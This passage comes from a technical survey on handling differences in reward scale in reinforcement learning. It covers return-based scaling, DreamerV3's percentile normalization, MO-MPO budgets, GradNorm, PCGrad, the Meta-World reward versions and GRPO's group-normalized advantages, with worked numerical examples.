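The middle term is usually much smaller than V[R]. For rewards with no pattern over time, V[G] is roughly V[R]/(1 − γ̄), so the middle term is about (1 − γ̄)V[R]. Dropping it gives the formula for σ².

The independence assumptions are crude. For example, once a value function has learned to anticipate rewards, changes in value depend on those rewards. But the method only needs to get the order of magnitude right, because the scales it corrects can differ by factors of thousands or more.

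The term V[γ]E[G²] accounts for the end of an episode. When γ is close to 1 and episodes last T steps on average, V[γ] is about 1/T. A value function that doesn't predict when an episode will end makes an error about as large as the whole return once every T steps, which adds about E[G²]/T to the average squared error.

### Simpler rules and the cases that break them

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards fails when a constant is added to every reward. Suppose a robot earns exactly 1 point at each step of a 100-step episode, with no discounting before the end. The standard deviation of its rewards is 0, so the rule would divide by zero, although the returns range from 1 to 100. With return-based scaling, E[G²] is about 3,384 and V[γ] is 0.0099, so σ is about 5.8. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also ignores the discount factor, which determines how many future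 rewards the value function must predict.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns does not account for their order. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give undiscounted returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1, while rewards of 2, −3, 2 and 2 give returns of 3, 1, 4 and 2. Both sets of returns have a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the second set jumps up and down and is harder to predict. Return-based scaling gives a σ of 1.2 for the first sequence and 2.5 for the second.

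Another simple rule multiplies the returns by 1 − γ, which divides them by the effective time horizon (100 when γ = 0.99). The largest possible error grows in proportion to the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller. If rewards are uncorrelated over time, the standard deviation of the returns grows only with the square root of the horizon, so dividing by the full horizon makes the errors too small.

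### The first large reward

Return-based scaling uses statistics from all the experience the agent has collected. Before the agent has received any reward, σ is 0. If σ were still close to 0 when a large reward arrived, the update could be enormous. Schaul and colleagues therefore divide by the largest of three numbers:

δ/max(σ, σ_V, σ_batch)

Here σ_V is the spread of the untrained value function's outputs, typically about 0.01, and it prevents division by zero. The other safeguard, σ_batch, is calculated with the same formula as σ but from the current training batch alone. It therefore includes the large reward even if the running statistics don't yet, which can happen when separate computers collect the experience and train the network.

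Suppose the first reward is 1,000 and the other 2,559 transitions in the batch have zero reward. Dividing by σ_V alone would turn an error of 1,000 into 100,000. The rewards in this batch have a standard deviation of about 19.8, so σ_batch reduces the scaled error to about 51 or less. Usually, σ_batch is smaller than σ and has no effect.

### One value output and ten

Schaul and colleagues tested return-based scaling on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory. They trained a separate agent on each game for a billion frames, using one random seed. Without scaling, the average loss was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others. Return-based scaling brought the losses into a narrower band than reward clipping, PopArt or a nonlinear transformation of the values did.

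With one value output, this made no meaningful difference to the scores. The researchers attribute the result mainly to Adam, which already compensated for the size of the losses. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the agent played about as well as one choosing actions at random, at every learning rate they tried. Reward clipping gave the best overall results with one output.

They also gave each agent ten value outputs that shared most of one network. Five outputs predicted the return from clipped rewards and five from unclipped rewards, with discount factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. Before each episode, a selection algorithm chose the output most likely to lead to a high score. Without scaling, the losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discount factors, and by more between clipped and unclipped rewards.

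With a separate σ for each output, the ten-output agent had much higher mean, median and capped mean scores. Without scaling, it did about as well as an agent with one output. Scaling also made the predictions of all ten outputs more accurate, especially those with low discount factors. This supports the theory that Adam corrects a scale common to the whole loss but not the ratios between losses that share a network.

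The scaled ten-output agent probably outperformed the one-output agent partly because it could pursue clipped rewards, which often lead to high Atari scores. But the unscaled ten-output agent could also pursue them, so the difference in performance between the two ten-output agents shows the effect of scaling.

PopArt, with separate statistics for each output, did almost as well by some measures but had a much lower median score, though Schaul and colleagues had not tuned its settings. They found that PopArt was unstable in Asterix, where the score counter returns to zero after 999,999, giving the agent a reward of about −1,000,000. PopArt's statistics adapted quickly to these rare rewards, and its scores collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling averages over all past experience, so its scale barely moved and learning stayed stable. But such a long average also makes σ adapt slowly when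 a task's scale changes.

Dividing by σ doesn't remove a constant offset from the returns. In Skiing, the player receives a large negative reward at every step, and the network needed 500 million frames to get its average prediction right. Setting the initial bias of the value output to the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed human level in under two billion frames.

### Small divisors and magnified noise

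Schaul and colleagues estimated the spread of the TD errors from returns rather than measuring it directly, because TD errors shrink as the value function improves. A divisor based on measured errors would shrink too, and the algorithm would keep enlarging the remaining approximation error.

They demonstrated the problem with a linear model that had to predict a constant zero from 100 random inputs. Plain gradient descent brought all the weights to zero. When the algorithm divided each error by the recent spread of errors, the model learned faster at first, but then became unstable and its error jumped by a factor of about 1,000. This cycle repeated indefinitely.

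Standardizing advantages carries the same risk. Suppose an agent has solved one task, where its advantages are ±0.01 and consist entirely of estimation error, while its advantages in a second task are ±1 and still informative. Standardizing each task separately turns both into ±1, so the noise from the first task becomes as large as the signal from the second. Standardizing with statistics pooled across both tasks would keep the noise at about ±0.014. A small standard deviation can mean either that a task uses small units or that the agent has little left to learn from it.

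The division is harmful because it amplifies noise relative to other parts of the update, such as the gradients of other tasks, and makes the policy take large steps when it should be converging.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports this effect in a model trained on mathematics problems. As the policy neared the best possible performance on its training problems, batch standardization kept enlarging the small remaining advantages. Without standardization, the advantages stayed small, the training reward was about the same, and the model did better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set.

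### DreamerV3's lower limit on the divisor

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. They wanted to use the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including a fixed weight of 0.0003 on the exploration bonus for random actions. The effect of that weight depends on the size of the advantages, so DreamerV3 rescales them, with a lower limit on the divisor to avoid magnifying noise.

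DreamerV3 measures the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch, and keeps a running average S of that distance. Its policy update is proportional to

(G − v(s))/max(1, S) · ∇ log π(a|s)

An advantage of 50 becomes 0.1 if S is 500 but stays at 50 if S is 0.01, because the divisor is then 1. The method therefore shrinks large returns without enlarging small ones.

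Because S is based on percentiles, it is less sensitive to outliers than the difference between the largest and smallest returns. For normally distributed returns, S is about 3.3 standard deviations. When the targets are normally distributed, the percentile version of PopArt that van Hasselt and colleagues suggested is equivalent to the usual version up to a constant factor.

The lower limit matters most when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent hasn't found any reward and its advantages are errors of about 0.0001. Standardizing them would raise them to about 1, more than 3,000 times the weight on the exploration bonus, and the agent could settle on arbitrary actions before finding any reward. With the lower limit, the advantages stay at about 0.0001 and the bonus keeps the agent exploring. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*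 that they found no settings that worked reliably across all their tasks when they standardized advantages or divided returns by their standard deviation.

DreamerV3 also differs from advantage standardization when rewards are plentiful, because its divisor is based on the returns. If S is 100 and a better value function reduces the typical advantage from 20 to 2, the scaled advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.02, whereas standardization would keep it near 1. The divisor is the same for every action, so it changes only the balance between the returns and the exploration bonus.

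Scaling by percentiles doesn't shrink large advantages if large returns are rare enough. If 1 percent of the returns in every batch are 1,000 and the rest are 0, both percentiles are 0, so the divisor is 1 and the large advantages reach the policy at full size. This may be uncommon in DreamerV3, because its return estimates include value predictions, which spread the effect of a reward over the states that lead to it.

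DreamerV3's value function predicts probabilities for a fixed set of exponentially spaced values, and the size of its gradient doesn't depend on the size of the target. A simpler method trains the network to predict symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9, and then reverses the transformation. But if the return is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, a network that minimizes squared error on the transformed values predicts about 31 instead of the average, 500. DreamerV3 avoids this error by averaging its exponentially spaced values in their original units.

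### Tests of percentile scaling

Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's stabilizing techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Return normalization was second in importance only to the changes to how the environment model is trained. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

DreamerV3 also had the highest score in the reward-scale category of BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. That score combines general skill with robustness to scale. To separate the two, the table shows the average published scores for five tasks with their original rewards and with rescaled rewards.

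| Agent | Original rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recurrent actor-critic | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

PPO, which normalized both rewards and advantages in these tests, scored almost as well when the rewards changed scale. It scored lower than DreamerV3 because it was weaker on the original tasks.

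*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO. On Atari with unclipped rewards, the techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO achieves with clipping, but they made little difference when rewards were clipped. Most of the gain came from the symlog transformation of value targets. Percentile scaling alone helped slightly with unclipped rewards and hurt slightly with clipped ones.

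The small effect of percentile scaling is hard to interpret because the researchers combined it with PPO's usual advantage standardization. If the advantages are standardized after scaling, the standardization cancels any divisor they all share. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats minibatch standardization, percentile scaling, and percentile scaling with a lower limit as separate variants of PPO.

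All these experiments with percentile scaling trained a separate agent for each task. An agent that learned several tasks with one network would need a separate S for each, and the lower limit would make the choice of units matter again. If one task's returns span 500 points and another's span 0.1, dividing by max(1, S) gives ranges of 1 and 0.1. This reduces the ratio between the ranges from 5,000 to 10. An engineer could remove the remaining imbalance by changing the second task's reward units or lower limit, but would have to know that 0.1 is a large difference in that task.

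## Limiting influence, balancing gradients and designing rewards to one scale, 2018–2025

Dividing returns, errors or advantages by a measured scale makes them comparable before the algorithm combines them. Engineers have also tried limiting how far each objective can move the policy, adjusting each task's gradient, and rewriting the rewards to a similar scale across tasks.

### A budget for each objective

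*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MO-MPO), which trains one policy on several rewards for the same actions. The designer gives each objective k a budget εₖ instead of a weight. The budget limits how much that objective can change the policy in one update.

MO-MPO learns a separate value function Qₖ(s, a) for each objective k, and each one predicts returns under the shared policy. If Qₖ were instead learned for a policy that chose the best actions for objective k alone, its predictions would be too high, because the shared policy also has to serve the other objectives.

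Each policy update has two steps. In the first, the algorithm finds an improved action distribution qₖ for each objective separately. This distribution maximizes the expected value of Qₖ, subject to the limit

KL(qₖ ‖ π_old) ≤ εₖ

The KL divergence, Σₐ q(a|s) log(q(a|s)/π(a|s)), measures how much a distribution q differs from a distribution π and is zero when they are identical. The limit applies to its average over states. The solution is

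qₖ(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

The temperature ηₖ controls how strongly qₖ favours actions with high values, and a lower temperature favours them more. The algorithm finds the temperature that fits the budget by minimizing

ηεₖ + η E_s[log Σₐ π_old(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/η)]

In the second step, the algorithm trains the policy network to match all the distributions by maximizing Σₖ Σₐ qₖ(a|s) log π(a|s) averaged over states. Another KL limit, β, keeps the new policy close to the old one. Every qₖ has equal weight in this step, so an objective with a larger budget has more influence only because its qₖ lies further from the old policy. Without β, the best match would be the plain average of the distributions.

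The temperature cancels the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both Qₖ and η by a factor c multiplies the whole expression being minimized by c, so when Qₖ grows by a factor c, the best temperature does too. The ratio Qₖ/ηₖ therefore stays the same, and so does qₖ.

### Three actions and a reward multiplied by 20

Abdolmaleki and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that chooses once between going left, up or right. Going left earns 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second. To work through an example, suppose going up earns 3 on both, and going right earns 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The agent starts by choosing each action with probability one third, and both budgets are 0.01.

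| | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (first, second) | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| q₁, for the first objective | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.385 |
| q₂, for the second objective | 0.385 | 0.343 | 0.272 |
| Average of q₁ and q₂ | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.329 |

Both temperatures are about 8.6. The average favours going up, which is a good compromise, and repeated updates strengthen that preference. Multiplying the first reward by 20 raises its temperature to about 172 and leaves every probability in the table unchanged.

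With a weighted sum, the multiplication changes which action is best. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the original totals for left, up and right are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so going up is best. After the multiplication they are 12, 31.5 and 40.5, so going right is best. Going right is also best with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which should favour the second objective, because the totals are now 5.6, 8.7 and 8.9. In the published experiment, the weighted-sum version of the algorithm also switched to going right in both cases, while MO-MPO's final policies did not change.

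### Influence on a step and weight on a return

A small-budget approximation shows how MO-MPO relates to standardization. When qₖ is close to the old policy, their KL divergence is roughly σₖ²/(2ηₖ²), where σₖ is the typical standard deviation of Qₖ across the actions in a state. Setting this equal to εₖ gives ηₖ ≈ σₖ/√(2εₖ), and therefore

qₖ(a|s) ≈ π_old(a|s)(1 + √(2εₖ) Aₖ(s, a)/σₖ)

where Aₖ is the advantage for objective k. For small budgets, MO-MPO thus does nearly the same thing as standardizing each objective's advantages separately and adding them with weights proportional to √εₖ. A budget five times as large gives an objective only about 2.2 times the weight.

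A budget therefore sets an objective's influence on each step rather than a weight on its return. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot would trade six points of speed for one of battery. A weighted sum can express that exchange rate, but a pair of budgets can't, because the effective weights also depend on σₖ, which changes with the policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that a choice of budgets does not correspond directly to any particular weighted sum. Budgets also remove the size of a penalty, as standardizing each reward separately does.

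They argue that budgets are still more intuitive than weights, because the designer doesn't have to know the scale of each reward. This is an advantage when one objective is measured in metres and another in kilowatt-hours, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

Budgets, like small divisors, can amplify errors in the value predictions. When the available actions hardly differ on an objective, the temperature falls until that objective has used its full budget, possibly on such errors. The errors are also large early in training, when Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that high budgets tend to destabilize learning. They generally choose values between 0.001 and 0.1, and give the main task a larger budget than penalties for energy or force. If a penalty's budget is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing.

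### What MO-MPO achieved in control tasks

In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world, a submarine loses a point per step and finds more valuable treasures further away. Ten treasures lie on the Pareto front. MO-MPO found policies for all ten and the weighted-sum version found eight, but MO-MPO was tried with 303 combinations of budgets and the weighted-sum version with 101 combinations of weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that the weighted-sum version would have found all ten with better-chosen weights.

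In the harder tasks, they trained policies with many budgets or weights and measured the hypervolume of each set of policies. With two objectives, this is the area between the scores of the best policies and a fixed poor score, so larger is better. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid running, low energy use | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
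| The same, halfway through training | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Running, energy penalty multiplied by 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
| Robot hand pressing a block gently | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial gently | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand lifting and orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid imitating recorded motion | 0.00000386 | 0.00000341 |

MO-MPO's largest advantage at the end of training came when the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by 10 without changing the weights or budgets. The weighted-sum policies then no longer ran well. This shows that budgets are robust to a change of units, but a designer who knew about the change could have divided the penalty's weight by 10. MO-MPO made no difference on the peg task, which has three objectives that agree with each other and have similar reward scales.

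In the motion-imitation task, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute part of this to policies that a user would not want because they put too much or too little emphasis on joint velocity. They trained only a few policies for this task because each run took so much computation.

They also tested the weighted sum with a single value function for the total reward. On the running task, its hypervolume was 2.2 million, which they compare with 26 million and 69 million for the versions with separate value functions. Those two figures come from the runs with the tenfold penalty, which used a different reference score. The comparable figures are probably 6.4 and 7.1 million, so separate value functions seem to have increased hypervolume about threefold rather than tenfold or more.

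On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg while keeping the force on its wrist low, MO-MPO improved on both objectives throughout training. Policies trained with weighted sums concentrated on one objective at first. Each result comes from a single trained policy, and the researchers tried only two pairs of weights.

### GradNorm and the length of gradients

MO-MPO limits each objective's effect on the policy's action probabilities. Researchers in supervised learning had already tried to balance tasks by adjusting their gradients, which requires no policy at all. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, gave each task's loss Lᵢ a weight wᵢ that changes during training. The algorithm measures the length Gᵢ of each weighted gradient, usually only in the last layer that the tasks share, and adjusts the weights to bring every length closer to the target

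Ḡ · rᵢ^α

Here Ḡ is the average gradient length. The ratio rᵢ is task i's current loss as a fraction of its starting loss, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks. A task that has improved less than average has a ratio above 1. The designer chooses α, which determines how much extra gradient such a task receives. With α = 0, every task has the same target gradient length. After each adjustment, the algorithm rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

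Suppose two tasks have unweighted gradients of lengths 100 and 1. With α = 0, the weights settle at about 0.02 and 1.98, which makes both weighted gradients 1.98 long. If instead α = 1 and the losses have fallen to 20 and 60 percent of their starting values, dividing those percentages by their average gives ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. The second task's weighted gradient should then be three times as long as the first's. The weights become about 0.0066 and 1.993, which makes the weighted gradients 0.66 and 1.99 long.

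Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on two artificial regression tasks that had the same form but output scales of 1 and 100. With equal weights, the larger task prevented the network from learning the smaller one. GradNorm raised the smaller task's weight and achieved a lower total error, with each task's error measured relative to its starting value.

They also trained a network to estimate depth, object categories and surface directions from photographs of rooms. Compared with equal weights, GradNorm reduced the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres, the category error from 70.1 to 67.8 percent and the direction error from 0.192 to 0.174. They then retrained the network with constant weights, set to the averages from the GradNorm run. This gave errors of 0.939 metres, 67.5 percent and 0.171, lower than GradNorm's for categories and directions but not for depth. Much of the benefit here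 seems to have come from finding good constant weights rather than from changing the weights during training.

All these experiments used supervised learning, and two features of GradNorm fit reinforcement learning poorly. First, it measures progress by the fall in a task's loss, but a value function's loss can rise as an agent improves, because the returns grow. Second, Chen and colleagues note that it tends to keep raising the weights of tasks on which the network is stuck. In a test on photographs of faces, the network never did better on two tasks than it would have by always giving the most common answer. An agent that has not yet found any reward in one of its tasks would pose a similar problem.

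Like per-task PopArt, GradNorm changes how much weight each task has in the shared network. Equalizing the lengths of the tasks' gradients also removes any factor a designer deliberately put on a loss.

### PCGrad and the direction of gradients

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, addressed the direction of gradients instead. They call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. In their view, conflict does the most harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the slope of the objective changes quickly along the step. The step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradients indicate.

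Their method, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), removes from each gradient the part that opposes another. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. It then adds the results. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection for each pair in random order. If two gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone.

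Suppose two tasks have gradients of lengths 100 and 1 at an angle of 120 degrees, for example g₁ = (100, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). Their plain sum is (99.5, 0.87). Its dot product with g₂ is about −49, so it lowers performance on the second task. PCGrad changes the gradients to (75, 43.3) and (0, 0.87). Their sum is (75, 44.2), and its dot product with g₂ is +0.75, so both tasks improve.

The projection prevents the harm but does not make the gradients equal in size. For two tasks, it multiplies the length of each gradient by the sine of the angle between the two gradients, so here the lengths become 86.6 and 0.87, still a ratio of 100 to 1. If the gradients are perpendicular, PCGrad does nothing, and the longer one still dominates the sum. Zhu and colleagues found almost perpendicular parameter changes in their language-model runs, so PCGrad would have very little to correct there.

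When gradients conflict, however, PCGrad gives the small gradient more weight. In the example, the new sum is 1.005g₁ + 51g₂. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always multiplies each task's gradient by at least 1. Each conflict with another task j can add as much as ‖gⱼ‖/‖gᵢ‖ to task i's multiplier, so small gradients can gain the most. The multipliers depend on the gradients' angles and lengths at each step, and the user does not set them.

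PCGrad can also change where training ends. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection reduces both to zero and learning stops, even if the sum of the two losses could still decrease. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad reaches either such a point or the lowest value of the sum. They consider stopping early unlikely in practice, because gradients from random batches rarely oppose each other exactly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyze in general.

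### Gains on the Meta-World benchmark

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object on a target. Researchers often use 10 of the tasks, called MT10, or all 50, called MT50. The agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a value function on stored experience and adds a bonus for random actions.

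A single agent trained with PCGrad solved all the tasks in MT10 and about 70 percent of those in MT50, while one trained without it learned fewer than half in each set. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as the PCGrad agent but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

Yu and colleagues also tested gradient length and direction separately. An agent that used PCGrad's gradient lengths with the original directions did much worse than full PCGrad and about as well as GradNorm. An agent that used only PCGrad's directions did better, but still worse than full PCGrad. They concluded that a good multi-task optimizer has to change both length and direction.

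### A plain sum with normalized rewards

Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had underestimated how well training on the plain sum of task losses works. They repeated the Meta-World experiments with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large policy weights and normalized rewards. On MT10, the plain sum performed as well as PCGrad and several other specialized methods. On MT50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. An MT50 run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, which needs a separate gradient for every task.

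An earlier implementation divided each reward by a moving statistic before storing it, so two nearly identical experiences could be stored with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues instead stored the original rewards and normalized them only when drawing a batch for training.

Their plain sum adds losses from rewards that they had already normalized, so their result doesn't show that reward scale is unimportant. They believe the plain sum did so badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards were not normalized. They also speculate that PCGrad's slight lead on MT50 comes from reducing the differences in return scale, and expect that PopArt would have a similar effect with much less computation.

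In supervised learning, they found no method that consistently beat the plain sum on three image datasets. In one of these, the depth-estimation loss was roughly a tenth of the object-labelling loss, so a moderate imbalance did not put the plain sum at a disadvantage. They suggest that specialized methods often help by preventing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

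Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good, and the researchers reused their MT10 settings on MT50 without retuning them. They also say the plain sum may do worse in some cases. Still, anyone who proposes a gradient method for reinforcement learning should compare it with a sum of normalized rewards, since a comparison with raw rewards can't show whether the method does more than correct their scale.

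### Two versions of the Meta-World rewards

The designers of Meta-World eventually changed the rewards themselves. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of them. For the original, V1, the designers wrote a reward for the pick-and-place task, then removed or altered parts of it for the other tasks. That pick-and-place reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success.

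For V2, they wrote a new reward for almost every task, and one of their stated aims was to keep differences in scale small. Each reward combines several conditions, such as having the object in the gripper. Each condition contributes a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means the agent has satisfied it. They multiplied the combined value by 10, so every task has the same maximum reward per step. They found that a maximum of 10 worked much better than a maximum of 1.

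The new rewards replaced the old ones without clear documentation, and researchers kept comparing results from different versions. McLean and colleagues reran several algorithms on both versions, with ten random seeds each. The table shows success rates in percent for three network designs that share parameters between tasks in different ways. The published scores come from a 2024 comparison that mixed the two versions.

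| Algorithm | MT10, published | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the published MT10 comparison, Soft Modularization came last, 17 points behind MOORE. When every algorithm used the same rewards, it came first under both versions of the rewards. The later designs' apparent progress over Soft Modularization was therefore largely due to the new rewards. The order on MT50 is less certain, because an appendix to *Meta-World+* gives MOORE 72.0 percent with the V2 rewards instead of 65.3, which would put it clearly ahead.

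The success rate on MT10 was 47 points higher with V2 for PaCo, compared with 22 points for MOORE and 14 for Soft Modularization. Testing only on a benchmark with well-matched rewards can therefore hide how much an algorithm depends on that matching.

McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published PCGrad results. With V1 rewards, they measured success rates of 70.5 percent on MT10 and 45.8 percent on MT50, where the original paper reported about 90 and 70 percent. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of the benchmark that no longer exists. Their text describes PCGrad as one of the two best methods on MT50, but in their table it scores well below MOORE, which reaches 61.2 percent with the same rewards. It is hard to tell from these figures whether PCGrad helps more when reward scales differ.

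Every multi-task algorithm they tested did better with V2. They attribute this mainly to the value function, which had a much lower loss with the V2 rewards. However, the lower loss is partly due to reward scale, since squared errors shrink when the rewards do. V2 also changed how the rewards guide the robot. Some V1 rewards guided it so badly that optimizing them never led to a high success rate, whereas the designers of V2 checked that PPO could learn at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a common scale from that of better guidance. Multiplying the V2 rewards by a different constant for each task would test scale alone.

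In meta-learning, where an agent practises on some tasks in order to adapt quickly to new ones, the effect of the reward version depended on the algorithm. MAML did equally well with both versions. Its baseline was a linear function fitted directly to each batch of returns, without gradient descent, so large returns could not destabilize it. RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its network receives the previous reward as an input and the V1 rewards were not normalized.

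Rewriting rewards is safer for a benchmark than for most applications. Meta-World scores agents by how often they complete the task, so its designers can change the rewards freely as long as agents still learn to succeed. When the reward is itself the goal, as with profit or energy use, rewriting it to fit a common range may change what the agent should do.

### Value losses with a bounded gradient

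Changing the value function's loss can also limit the effect of reward scale. A categorical value function assigns a probability pⱼ to each possible return zⱼ in a fixed set and predicts the average, Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ. The algorithm converts each target into probabilities tⱼ, often by splitting the probability between the two nearest values in the set. If those values are 0 and 10, a target of 7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 0 and 0.7 on 10. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σⱼ tⱼ log pⱼ.

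The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's jth output, before the outputs become probabilities, is pⱼ − tⱼ. It lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. So a task with huge returns can no longer produce value gradients thousands of times as large as another task's.

Tasks with different reward scales can still influence the network unequally under this bound. If the possible returns are spaced 10 apart, returns of 0 and 10 have completely different targets, while the targets for returns of 0 and 1 differ by only 0.1 in each probability. The small-scale task therefore trains the network only weakly to distinguish good states from bad ones. DreamerV3's exponentially spaced values reduce this problem, and the per-task reward scaling of Nauman and colleagues avoids it. The policy's update still depends on the size of the advantages, whichever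 loss the value function uses.

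## Group-normalized advantages in language models, 2024–2026

Many algorithms for training language models have no value function, so they can correct for reward scale only in the rewards or advantages. DeepSeekMath (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the best known of these, GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which takes a lot of memory and compute when the policy is a large language model. GRPO instead samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction.

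### A group of 16 answers

Suppose a model gives G answers to a prompt, and a program checks them and assigns rewards R₁ to R_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage, and GRPO then updates the policy with PPO's limit on the probability ratio.

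In GRPO, each prompt acts as a small task with its own reward scale, like a game under per-task PopArt. PopArt averages its statistics over thousands of rollouts, while GRPO computes them from one group and then discards them.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model fails once in 16 attempts. The mean reward is 15/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.242. The failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. (With the usual correction for small samples, these become −3.75 and +0.25.) If the model succeeds only once, the success gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight right and eight wrong, the advantages are ±1. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

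### The gradient of an arcsine

Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular prompt correctly. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is

E[(R − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π] = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))

This holds because E[R ∇ log π] is the gradient of the expected reward, which is p, and the baseline contributes nothing. By the chain rule, the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is

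2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whereas a policy gradient without the division follows the gradient of p.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result as a case of a general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. In the methods they study, an answer's coefficient in the update depends only on whether it is right and how many of the other answers are right. The expected update is then ∇p multiplied by a function of p, so it is the gradient of a single objective. The weight in the table is the derivative of that objective with respect to p, which measures how much a small increase in p raises the objective.

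| Method, with large groups | Objective for one prompt | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on correct answers only | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

Dividing by a standard deviation that changes during training can produce updates that aren't the gradient of any function. A right-or-wrong reward avoids this problem because its standard deviation depends only on p, the probability of a right answer. Graded scores may not avoid it, because two policies with the same average score can have different standard deviations.

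All four objectives increase with p, so for a single prompt they have the same best policy. Davis and Recht point out that this also holds across many prompts if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them correctly every time. The choice of objective then affects only how training reaches that policy.

The choice matters when doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another. Suppose one version of a model solves two problems 65 and 90 percent of the time, and another solves them 50 and 99 percent of the time. The first has the higher average accuracy, 77.5 percent compared with 74.5. But its arcsine values add up to 4.37 and the second's to 4.51, so the second scores higher under GRPO's objective.

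Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p, though they say the effects are hard to predict when there are many questions. They compare the choice to picking between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task.

### Weights in small groups

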